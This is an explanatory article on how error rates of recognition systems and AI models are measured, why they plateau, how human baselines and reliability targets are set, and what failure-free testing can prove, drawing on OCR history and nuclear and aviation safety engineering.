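# Do AI error rates level off above zero, and what counts as human-level reliability?

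## Error rates, error floors and human baselines

Engineers test machines that read handwriting or transcribe speech on cases with known answers, and report the share each machine gets wrong as its error rate. They have done this since the 1960s, often giving people the same cases for comparison. Machine error rates have mostly fallen over that time, but there is still disagreement about whether they level off above zero and about when a machine counts as being as reliable as a person.

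Whether a machine makes fewer errors than people, whether its error rate is still falling, and whether that rate is low enough for the job are separate questions. *Singularity Skepticism 4*, a blog post from about 2018 by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the simplest picture: the human error rate is a flat line, and the machine's rate falls exponentially, crosses that line and keeps falling. If this always happened, the crossing would settle nearly everything. But a machine could pass people and then stop improving, for example by falling from 10% to 1.5% on a task where people err 2% of the time and staying at 1.5% for a decade. Another could halve its error rate every two years and still, at 4%, be far too unreliable for a job that requires 0.1% or less. In some jobs people also make too many errors, so matching them proves little.

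### Counting errors

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, define the error rate as how often a classifier can be expected to get future cases wrong. A test can only estimate this rate, using a finite set of cases and a reference, which is the list of answers the scorer treats as correct. The estimate depends on the task, the test set and the reference, so speech recognition, for example, has no single error rate. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list error rates for English from around 2023–4 that range from 1.4% for clean audiobook recordings to 25.5% for dinner-party talk recorded by distant microphones.

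With isolated digits, right and wrong are obvious. Transcripts are harder to score, because a machine may drop words or add extra ones, and then the two lists of words no longer line up. Scoring software therefore finds the cheapest set of corrections that turns one into the other. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a slide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives as:

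WER = (inserted + deleted + substituted words) ÷ (words in the reference)

Suppose the speaker said *the meeting starts at nine on Friday* and the machine wrote *meeting starts at five on on Friday*. The machine deleted "the", substituted "five" for "nine" and inserted a second "on". That makes three errors against seven reference words, a word error rate (WER) of 43%. The deletion and insertion are harmless and the substitution gives the wrong meeting time, but WER counts all three equally. Insertions add to the number of errors but not to the number of reference words, so WER can exceed 100%.

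The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. Not counting spaces, the machine deleted three letters, changed two and added two. That makes seven errors for the 30 letters in the reference, a CER of 23%. Researchers use CER for handwriting, and for languages such as Chinese whose writing does not mark where words end.

A machine can also leave a case unanswered, which engineers call rejection. Suppose a digit reader gets 20 of 1,000 digits wrong, and it is then set to pass the 50 digits it scores as least certain to a clerk. If 15 of the 20 mistakes were among those 50, the machine now makes 5 errors on 950 digits. Its error rate has dropped from 2% to about 0.5%, although it reads no digit better than before. An error rate after rejection therefore means little without the share of cases rejected, so engineers plot the two against each other.

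### Why a curve goes flat

A plateau is a stretch of time, data or computing power over which a measured error rate stops falling. It looks the same on a graph whether it occurs because the input does not contain the answer, the reference answers are wrong, the method has reached its limit, or the test is too small to register further gains.

Some inputs have more than one plausible answer. A handwritten stroke with a small hook might be a 1 or a 7. If 90% of the people who draw that exact shape mean a 1, a reader does best by always answering 1, and will still be wrong in 10% of such cases. If 2% of all digits are that ambiguous and the rest are clear, no reader, human or machine, can get below 0.2% error overall. This minimum is called the error floor, or Bayes error. For two classes, it is the average, over all inputs, of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), where η(x) is the probability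 that input x belongs to class 1. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, point out that the floor is zero when the classes do not overlap, so a floor above zero has to be shown for each task rather than assumed.

The floor also depends on what the reader gets to see. Show a clerk the whole postcode, and the doubtful stroke may stop being doubtful. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, builds this into a theory. The best reliability a task allows, R\*, is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input can remove (a cousin of the error rate, on a different scale). The shortfall splits in two:

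1 − R\* = δ_r + δ_u

Here δ_r is the part that more context could resolve, and δ_u is the subjective part, where there is no settled answer. Among benchmarks on which the leading language models score about the same, Majumdar finds that scores are near perfect on the mathematics tests but well below that on Natural Questions and QuAC, two sets of more ambiguous questions. That fits an error floor caused by ambiguity, though a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern.

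Ishida and colleagues proposed measuring the floor directly by asking many people to label each item and averaging the share who are in the minority. Ushio and colleagues show that on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, this method puts the floor above the error rate of an existing model, using labels from about 50 people for each of 10,000 test images. A true floor cannot be higher than a model's error rate, except through chance in sampling. Ishida and colleagues had suggested that a score below the floor may mean the model has overfitted to the test set. Ushio and colleagues instead attribute the result to the labels, because people labelled images that had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels effectively date from before the shrinking. Disagreement between people reflects how hard they find the task under those conditions, and it can be well above the minimum error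 rate that the input imposes.

The evidence for a real floor is better if careful people, given the same input and plenty of time, disagree about the items the machines miss, and if errors fall when someone supplies more context. If even one system reliably achieves a lower error rate without having seen the test, the supposed floor is not real.

Mistakes and arbitrary choices in the reference, known as label noise, make even a perfect system appear to make errors. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system will have a measured error rate of 0.5%, and a system with a lower rate has reproduced some of the labellers' mistakes. References can contain far more errors than that. According to the NIST slide, the human-made closed captions in one collection of news broadcasts had a word error rate (WER) of 10.3%, so a flawless recogniser scored against them would appear to make roughly one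 error in every ten words.

Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, rescored one research system's output on a well-known set of telephone calls. Correcting the reference transcript and changing the scoring rules cut the system's WER from 4.6% to 2.3%, with no change to the recogniser. Most of the corrections undid a script that had turned every "I'm" into "I am". A little of the gain came from no longer counting hesitations and "uh-huh"s rather than from fixing the transcript, and a sceptic could call that making the test easier.

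An expert can find label noise by judging, without seeing the answer key, the items that several good systems all get "wrong" in the same way. If the expert agrees with the systems, the plateau comes from errors in the key. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks that models kept failing had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

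A method can stop improving while its error rate is still far above the floor. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models tie short of a test's ceiling, and saturation when they tie close to it. Their index cannot distinguish the two because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. They note that a new kind of model may end a stagnation. We can tell that a method has reached its limit when a different design, or people, do better on the same test. A good human score is especially useful because it proves that the input contains the necessary information. When no better method exists yet and people do no better than the machine, it is very hard to tell whether the method has reached its limit or the error rate has reached its floor.

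A small test can also make error rates appear to level off. If a digit reader makes 20 errors on 10,000 items, its measured error rate is 0.2%. Another 10,000 items would have given a somewhat different count, and the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way of putting limits on a proportion, gives a 95% range of roughly 0.12% to 0.31% for the true rate. A new reader that makes 12 errors on a fresh 10,000 items has a measured error rate 40% lower, but the difference could easily be luck. Even a reader with no errors might have a true rate of up to about 0.04%. Once good systems reach such low error rates, their scores fluctuate by chance, and the curve looks flat whether or not the systems are improving. Testing both readers on the same items makes the comparison more precise, but the result still depends on a dozen or so items. If a much larger test shows clear differences between the systems,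 the apparent plateau was due to the small size of the original test.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the textbook margin of error behaves erratically for proportions near 0% or 100%. It recommends alternatives, including the Clopper-Pearson range, which tends to be too wide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) considers a model that gets every question right on a small test. The textbook formula then gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's error rate is known exactly.

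Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What Size Test Set Gives Good Error Rate Estimates?*, worked out how large a test set character recognition systems need. For an expected error rate of about 1%, they recommend at least 10,000 statistically independent characters, for example 100 from each of 100 writers. A test of 10,000 characters would produce about 100 errors at that rate, while at 0.2% it would take 50,000 characters to expect the same number. Independence matters as much as the total, because 10,000 characters from three writers would mostly measure how well the system reads those three people's handwriting.

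Many current tests are in this position, though it is hard to say how many. Akhtar and colleagues rate 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated, and they find less saturation in larger tests. Both results depend partly on their formula, which divides the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores by a standard error that shrinks as a test grows. To limit the influence of the largest tests, the formula treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had only 100. When they used the full item counts instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the ranking hardly changed.

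### Nines and exposure

When errors become rare, engineers tend to describe reliability by the number of nines in the success rate. Three nines is 99.9%, and five nines is 99.999%. The count is meaningful only with a unit of exposure, which is whatever counts as one chance to fail, such as a word, a mile, a flight hour or a step in a task. Three nines per word is a different standard from three nines per flight.

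According to Jurafsky and Martin, Switchboard, the collection of telephone calls behind the test that Faria and colleagues rescored, has 2,430 conversations and about 3 million words, or some 1,200 words per six-minute call. At 99.9% accuracy per word, a transcript would have about one wrong word per call. That error rate of 0.1% is far below the 5.1% to 5.9% that speech researchers quote for human transcribers. If a failure is a crash, 99.9% reliability per mile means that somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year crashes ten times a year. At 99.9% per flight, an airport with 500 departures a day has a crash every other day. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per hour. If flights last two hours, 99.9% per flight allows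 500,000 times as many catastrophic errors as that target.

Converting an error rate from one unit to another, such as from words to documents, requires an assumption about how errors are distributed. If errors are independent, a machine that gets 99.9% of words right will produce a 1,000-word document with no wrong words about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Getting 99.9% of such documents entirely right would require about 99.9999% accuracy per word. Real errors cluster, for example in a noisy stretch of a recording or on a badly scanned page, so at the same average error rate, more documents have no errors and a few have many.

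An average also hides how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues, who test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software), leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a respectable average. Such rare and often severe errors, called tail failures, need to be counted separately. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, does this by scoring whether the new service works and, separately, whether the agent damaged any service that was already running. Its standard for damage is the "five nines" used in networking, or about one chance in 100,000. By that standard, an agent that improves from 95% to 97% task success is still far from deployable.

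### Choosing the people

A human baseline is also an error rate, with its own task, test set, reference and margin of error. Whoever measures it must choose the participants and decide how they work. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) observed in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning had no agreed standard for doing this.

The people in a human baseline might be passers-by, paid online workers, trained clerks or the best specialist in the country. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. They then report what percentage of the sample the machine beats, so that passing the median person and reaching the 99th percentile are separate results. This sample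 suits their purpose of measuring general intelligence, but the relevant baseline for reading X-rays is the performance of radiologists.

Working conditions can matter as much as skill. A transcriber who can replay the recording will beat one who hears it once. In the picture-question tests in *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), viewing conditions alone changed human accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Access to a dictionary, the internet or a zoom button also changes the result. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had and what resources they could use.

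A human baseline also depends on whether it measures one person or several. If each of three readers independently gets 2% of yes-or-no cases wrong, their majority answer, a committee baseline, is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. Human parity is the claim that a machine's error rate on a given test is no higher than a human baseline. A machine with a 0.5% error rate has therefore reached parity with the single reader, but it makes about four times as many errors as the committee. Real committees gain less accuracy because people tend to get the same ambiguous cases wrong.

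## Reading handprinted characters, 1960–1992

People misread about 3% of handprinted characters seen out of context, according to *Pattern Recognition by Machine*, a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser. The figure seems to come from an experiment that Neisser and Paul Weene published the same year, using characters that visitors to Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts had printed at the front gate. Munson (1969), in *Computer Recognition of Hand-printed Text*, reports that the subjects in that experiment got 4.1% of the characters wrong on average, and 3.2% when they all voted on each one. So the 3% is probably the error rate of the group vote, and the average reader made over a quarter more errors than the group.

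John Munson, of the Stanford Research Institute, ran a similar test. Seventeen people printed the 46 characters used in the programming language FORTRAN (capitals, digits and a few symbols), and five readers classified the 782 images on a screen, one at a time in random order. Their error rates ranged from 3.0% to 6.4%, averaging 4.5%. Combining the five readers' answers by vote still left 3.2% wrong, or about 25 characters. If the readers had made their mistakes independently, fewer than 0.1% would have been wrong after the vote. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have come from characters that several readers misread, which suggests that the cause was unclear images rather than lapses of attention. Digitising may have contributed, since each image was only 24 points square. Munson reported a human error rate of 11% on another researcher's collection, which had very crude images.

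People did much better with the handwriting of a single writer, Munson himself. Ten readers averaged 0.7% errors on characters from his program sheets, and their vote got only two of 1,042 wrong. He had corrected badly malformed characters when he noticed them, but had otherwise avoided printing with unnatural care. Munson thought legibility depended most on the writers' training and motivation. The makers of commercial machines at the time aimed for error and rejection rates of 0.1% or less, and they counted on writers having been trained to print for a machine.

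Munson concluded that neither people nor machines could read isolated characters printed by untrained writers accurately enough, and that a machine would have to use context. At a 3.2% error rate per character, a 20-character line would be read without error only about half the time, assuming independent errors. A person reading a program can often tell from the rest of the line whether a mark is a 2 or a Z.

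### The Census conference of 1992

By the end of the 1980s, staff at the US Census Bureau had been hearing for almost three decades that machines would soon be able to read handwriting. They asked NIST to help check, and the two agencies organised a test that Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) describe in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*. Twenty-nine organisations from North America and Europe agreed to take part, and 26 sent in results from more than 45 systems. The participants included IBM, AT&T Bell Laboratories, Kodak, several universities and NIST itself.

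Each participant received a disc of characters that software had already cut out of filled-in forms. The participants ran their own systems, without supervision, and returned the answers for scoring. Because the characters came without context, the results covered only one step in reading a form, and the organisers warned potential buyers not to rely on them. With no rejection allowed, the error rates were:

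| Test | Characters | Lowest error rate | About half the systems were below | Highest error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 58,646 | 1.56% | 5% | 20.7% |
| Capital letters | 11,941 | 3.7% | 10% | 34.0% |
| Lower-case letters | 12,000 | 12.7% | 20% | 48.0% |

OCR Systems, a company in Pennsylvania, had the 1.56% error rate. AT&T came next with 3.16%, and another 22 systems had error rates between 3.16% and 5.0%, although they used very different methods. But the German company AEG did best on both tests of letters.

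OCR Systems had half the error rate of its nearest rival on the same 58,646 digits, a gap too large to be due to chance. The images therefore contained enough information to do much better than the many systems with error rates between 3% and 5%, and that range was not a barrier.

Some of the errors came from differences between the training and test data. NIST had supplied over 300,000 training characters from forms filled in by Census Bureau field workers, while the test characters came from 500 high-school students who filled in the forms in class. The students' digits were more varied and included far more crossed sevens, the European form with a bar through the stem. Kodak cut its error rate from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding crossed sevens to its training set. After the conference, AEG cut its rate from 3.4% to 2.9% by retraining on its own collection of characters.

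NIST also trained a simple recogniser on each group's digits separately and tested it on both. Trained on the field workers' digits, it misread 1.7% of other field workers' digits and 6.8% of the students'. Trained on the students' digits, it misread 3.5% of the field workers' and 3.8% of the students'. The difference between the groups may not be entirely due to the writers, because NIST used older software to cut up the field workers' forms. That software failed more often on touching characters, so it may have left out many of the hard ones. MNIST, the digit test that became a standard in the following decades, descends from both collections.

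### How NIST made the answer key

The students had copied given text onto the forms, but NIST couldn't rely on that text as the reference. People swap characters when they copy, and some write the wrong thing on purpose, "for reasons that have to do with being human", as Wilkinson, Garris and Geist (1992) put it in *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training*, so someone had to look at the characters. For the training set, a single laboratory worker had done this one character at a time, which took about six months.

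For the test set, NIST's own recogniser first labelled each character, and was right about 90% of the time. A checker then looked at one screen of up to 1,024 images that the recogniser had put in the same class, and marked those that did not belong. In a second pass, the checker saw the marked images one at a time and relabelled or discarded them. Relabelled images went back for another check. When checkers disagreed, an image could go back and forth between the two passes, so everything that remained was accepted or discarded in a final pass.

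This was quick, but it gave the recogniser's first guess an advantage. A mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 looks like a 4 on a screen full of 4s, but the same checker might have called it a 9 if it had appeared alone. This label noise would have raised the measured error rates. The discards lowered them by removing some of the least legible images from the test.

### Ambiguous characters and the ideal reader

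Wilkinson, Garris and Geist distinguish two kinds of ambiguous character. With writer ambiguity, two people draw the same shape, apart from its position, tilt or slant, but mean different characters, as with the hooked stroke that might be a 1 or a 7. With reader ambiguity, different people label the same image differently, or one person labels it differently under different conditions, as with the 4 on the screen full of 4s.

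They illustrate how far ambiguity could go by drawing four shapes that between them can stand for all ten digits:

- one could be a 1 or a 7
- one could be a 0, 2, 6 or 8
- one could be a 3 or a 5
- one could be a 4 or a 9.

Suppose people wrote all their digits this way and used each digit equally often. The best strategy would be to pick one digit for each shape and always answer with it. That would be right for four digits out of ten, so the error floor would be 60%. Real handwriting is far less ambiguous. Wilkinson, Garris and Geist expected most digits to be clear and most of the others to be readable as either of two digits, but they did not measure how many of the test images were ambiguous.

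They did define what an ideal reader would do with them. Each image has ten probabilities, one for each digit, which add up to 1 and describe how often the image would stand for that digit across a given set of writers and readers. The ideal reader answers with the most probable digit and gives that digit's probability as its confidence. It gets every clear character right with a confidence of 1. If a shape is a 4 in 70% of cases and a 9 in 30%, the ideal reader answers 4 with a confidence of 0.7.

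The ideal reader's average error rate is the error floor for that population. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) notes that a real system could beat this rate on a particular test by luck, but not on average. Geist and Wilkinson also expected that an ideal reader might be better than people. But because the definition includes readers, disagreement between people can make the floor look higher than it is, as with the shrunken photographs.

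### Error rates after rejection

An ideal reader's confidences would also help decide which characters to pass to a clerk. Suppose 980 of 1,000 digits are clear, and each of the other 20 is equally likely to be either of two digits. If the ideal reader classifies all 1,000, it makes about 10 errors, a rate of 1%. If it rejects the 20 doubtful digits, it makes none. It would have read about half of those 20 correctly, but nobody could have known which ones.

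Most participants in the conference supplied a confidence for each answer, so Geist and Wilkinson could reject the least certain answers step by step and see how the error rate fell. For nearly all the systems, the following formula matched the digit results closely up to a rejection rate of 15%:

e(r) = [(e₀ − e_min) × exp(−r/r₀) + e_min] ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the share of characters rejected and e(r) is the error rate on the rest. The part in square brackets is the remaining errors as a share of all characters, and dividing by 1 − r turns it into a share of those answered. The error rate with no rejection is e₀. A smaller r₀ means rejection removes errors faster. The minimum-error term, e_min, stands for errors that rejection does not remove because the system's confidence in them is as high as in its correct answers.

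For IBM's system, the fitted values were about 3.5% for e₀, 0.16% for e_min and 5.2% for r₀. With these values, the formula gives an error rate of 1.5% when the system rejects 5% of the digits and 0.7% when it rejects 10%. About 41% of the first half of those rejected digits were errors, but only about 16% of the second half. As the system removed more errors, it had to reject more correct answers to find the next one. If it had rejected only wrong answers, it would have reached zero errors after rejecting 3.5% of the digits.

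The "minimum error", e_min, describes how well a system's confidences pick out its own mistakes. It is not the error floor of the task, since it varied widely between systems that read the same digits. For many it was close to zero. For OCR Systems, the most accurate system in the test, it was 1.34%, compared with a total error rate of 1.55% in the fit, so that system's confidences did little to identify its wrong answers. A value of zero does not mean that the digits were all unambiguous, since a system can give low confidences to the ambiguous ones.

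Participants could also make their rejections look better than they were. One system answered with an illegal character for 90% of the digits it was going to reject, so those answers were certain to be wrong. Nearly every rejection then removed an error, but only because the system had introduced those errors itself.

NIST was puzzled that so many different systems produced curves of nearly the same shape. In the conference report, Wilkinson and colleagues suggested that the systems might be approaching a limit set by the characters. Yet the curves were far worse than perfect rejection would give, and they called this a paradox that needed further research. Having a person read the same digits could show whether the limit was real.

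### One person against the machines

Jon Geist, who had chaired the conference's organising committee, classified the first 10,000 test digits one at a time, without seeing the answers. He worked at about two characters a second. His error rate was 1.57%, nearly the same as OCR Systems' 1.56%. According to the conference report of August 1992, machine reading of isolated digits was approaching human performance.

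In December, Geist and Wilkinson looked at the same result again and called the comparison misleading. Geist had typed a question mark whenever a digit seemed ambiguous, and the scoring had counted every question mark as an error. His 157 errors consisted of:

- 122 question marks, or 1.22% of the digits
- 35 wrong answers among the 9,878 digits he did classify, or 0.35%.

The machines had to guess. Guessing at random among the ten digits would have got about 12 of Geist's 122 right and lowered his error rate to 1.45%. If every one were a choice between two digits, tossing a coin would have got 61 right, for an error rate of 0.96%. Picking the likelier digit might have done better still. So if everyone had been forced to answer, Geist would probably have beaten the best machine, but perhaps not by much.

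The difference was much larger when both Geist and the machines could decline to read a digit. Geist rejected 1.22% of the digits and misread 0.35% of the rest. At the same rejection rate, every machine's error rate was more than four times as high. The fitted formula gives OCR Systems an error rate of about 1.5%, hardly better than with no rejection. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% range for Geist's 35 errors in 9,878 digits extends only to about 0.5%. The similar curves were therefore not evidence that the characters had set a limit on accuracy. Geist could pick out the ambiguous digits and read the others well, which the machines could not yet do.

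Geist's question marks also give a rough idea of what the lowest possible error rate might be. If each of the 122 digits he marked was equally likely to be either of two numerals, and all the others were clear, an ideal reader would get about 0.6% wrong. But this estimate relies on one man's quick judgement of which images were ambiguous, and a more careful reader might have found some of the 122 legible. The reference answers are also uncertain, because the checkers may have been wrong about some of the 35 digits counted as Geist's errors.

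The main weakness of the comparison is that it had only one human subject, Geist, who was hardly typical because he had helped run the test and write about its answer key. Munson's five readers had differed by a factor of two on the same characters, and we can't tell where a single reader falls in such a range. Geist and Wilkinson thought it unlikely that more writers and readers would overturn a fourfold difference, which seems reasonable for the result with rejection. The forced-choice result is much less certain, because an ordinary difference between readers could reverse it.

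More readers alone would not have produced a full human curve. Geist and Wilkinson observed that people are happy to reject a doubtful character but uncomfortable with, and perhaps incapable of, attaching a probability to it. They suggested having several people go through the images repeatedly. On the first pass, each person would classify only the clear characters. On the next, they would give two possible digits for any that could be either, and so on. Pooling the answers might approximate the ideal reader's probabilities.

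Later measurements of human error on another set of digits, from the US Postal Service, differ even though the data are the same. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (2007) reports an average error rate of 2.37% after removing four trials with mislabelled images. It cites earlier measurements of 2.5% by Bromley and Säckinger and 1.51% by Dong and colleagues. A machine with a 2% error rate would count as human-level by the first two figures but not by the third.

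## Failure rates in safety engineering, 1975–1993

While recognition researchers were counting misread characters, engineers in nuclear power and aviation were trying to estimate the rates of failures that had hardly ever happened. There were too few reactor accidents to measure how often operators responded correctly. Engineers had to decide how often a failure would be tolerable, then look for evidence that a plant or an aircraft would fail less often than that.

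### Estimating human error

Nuclear engineers needed human error rates because an operator's mistake can defeat working equipment. A 1985 estimate attributed 50% to 70% of the risk at nuclear power plants to human error, according to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009).

The first formal method for estimating such errors came from weapons work. According to *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012), Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented an early version of his Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1962. He and his colleagues spent the 1960s collecting error data, mainly on the assembly of nuclear weapons. They then used the method in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants.

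A human error probability is the number of errors made in one action, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, divided by the number of opportunities to make them. To estimate it, an analyst breaks a job into such actions and looks up a standard probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, poor labelling or lack of training. Finally, the analyst allows for mistakes that make further mistakes more likely, and for the chance that somebody notices an error in time.

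Boring gives typical error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for skilled actions. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) uses a general error rate of 0.003 when stress is at the best level for the work. For an operator in a very stressful emergency, such as a large break in the reactor's cooling system, it uses 0.25 (range 0.03 to 0.75).

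The 0.25 was an educated guess based on two military studies. In one, 153 aircraft commanders who had survived emergencies in flight described 2,450 critical actions, of which 15% had made things worse or failed to help. In the other, 24 soldiers had to repair a radio while believing that stray artillery shells were landing closer and closer, and 8 of them panicked and fled. Swain's team judged that reactor operators would do worse than aircrews, who practised for emergencies, but better than raw recruits, and chose a number in between. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that the 15% was a share of the incidents the commanders reported, not of all their opportunities for error, and that nobody could interview the crews who had died.

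They also estimated that an operator's error probability would be 0.9 five minutes after a large break, 0.1 after half an hour and 0.01 after several hours, provided that the automatic safety systems worked. No such accident had ever happened, and they called these estimates speculative. If they were right, a machine with a 1% error rate would be less reliable than the same operator on an ordinary day but far more reliable five minutes into the emergency.

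J. C. Williams's Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Kelly and Boring date to 1986, is quicker to use. The analyst picks the closest match from a few general task types, each with its own error probability, and multiplies that probability by factors for conditions such as unfamiliarity or shortage of time.

Checking can lower the failure rate a great deal. Suppose a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 100 times, and a colleague who checks the valve misses one mistake in ten. If the two errors are independent, the valve stays in the wrong position once in 1,000 times. But if the colleague takes the technician's word for it half the time, the check misses 55% of the mistakes, and the valve stays wrong more than five times as often. THERP accounts for this kind of dependence with five levels, from zero to complete.

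The Reactor Safety Study had been more generous. It gave each operator an error probability of 0.1 half an hour into the accident, assumed at least three qualified operators would be present, and put their joint error probability at about 0.001, as if they would err independently. Swain and Guttmann later thought this might have been too optimistic, and quoted a comment on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that members of a team can unintentionally reinforce one another's wrong impressions. Combining the votes of Munson's handprint readers had removed far fewer errors than independence would predict, even though they had worked separately.

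It is hard to say how accurate these methods are. Boring believes that the gradual accumulation of data has allowed plausible and valid predictions, but says that data on rare, serious events are so scarce that analysts often rely on expert judgement. He cites a review's count of 39 methods, which adjust for anywhere from one to 50 conditions. Kelly and Boring date a benchmarking exercise at Halden, in Norway, to 2006–2010, three decades after the Reactor Safety Study. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their probabilities were good enough for comparing designs and procedures within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants. The values for routine actions are more trustworthy than those for emergencies because analysts can count routine errors.

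### Targets for tolerable failure

The best-known target in safety engineering is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators derived it from accident records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, roughly a tenth of them caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse, so all the systems together could cause at most one such accident per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

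The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure rather than to the whole aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a failure with this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because a critical system is likely to be one of many on board.

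Other industries have a choice of targets. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that first appeared in the late 1990s, has four safety integrity levels. They use different units for a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, and for one that is in control all or much of the time:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
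|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The standard's levels do not apply to people, but on the same scale an operator with an error probability of 0.003 would fall in level 2, and one with a probability of 0.25 would not reach level 1.

None of these targets compares a machine's performance with a person's on the same task. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as a case where that comparison matters. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients even if its failure rate were far above 10⁻⁹.

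### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system has worked correctly n times in a row. If it fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. For the digit reader with no errors in 10,000, the rule gives a limit of 0.03%. The Clopper-Pearson range gives a slightly higher limit, 0.04%, because it leaves 2.5% rather than 5% above its upper end. A single failure in n tests raises the rule's limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

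The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years. The same calculation gives the number of miles a driverless car must cover before a clean record is much evidence of its safety. The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use, the testers notice every failure and nobody changes the system during testing.

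In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued against certifying flight software by testing. Their target was a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They noted that such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

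Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test without failures. If the person knew nothing about the failure rate beforehand, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). So after 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the system must already have run for a billion. Only strong reasons held before the test could justify more confidence.

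Both papers also considered extrapolating from how software improves as engineers fix it. Butler and Finelli took a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

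Software failure rates can level off for a different reason than error rates in character recognition. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the faults left after each repair are harder to find. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and in some large systems reliability levelled off when the average repair did as much harm as good. A program without those faults could have done better, so the task itself did not set the limit.

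The argument does not apply equally to all software. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so engineers cannot speed up their testing in the same way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully measure software reliability in at least one real case, though probably not in every case.

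### Evidence other than testing

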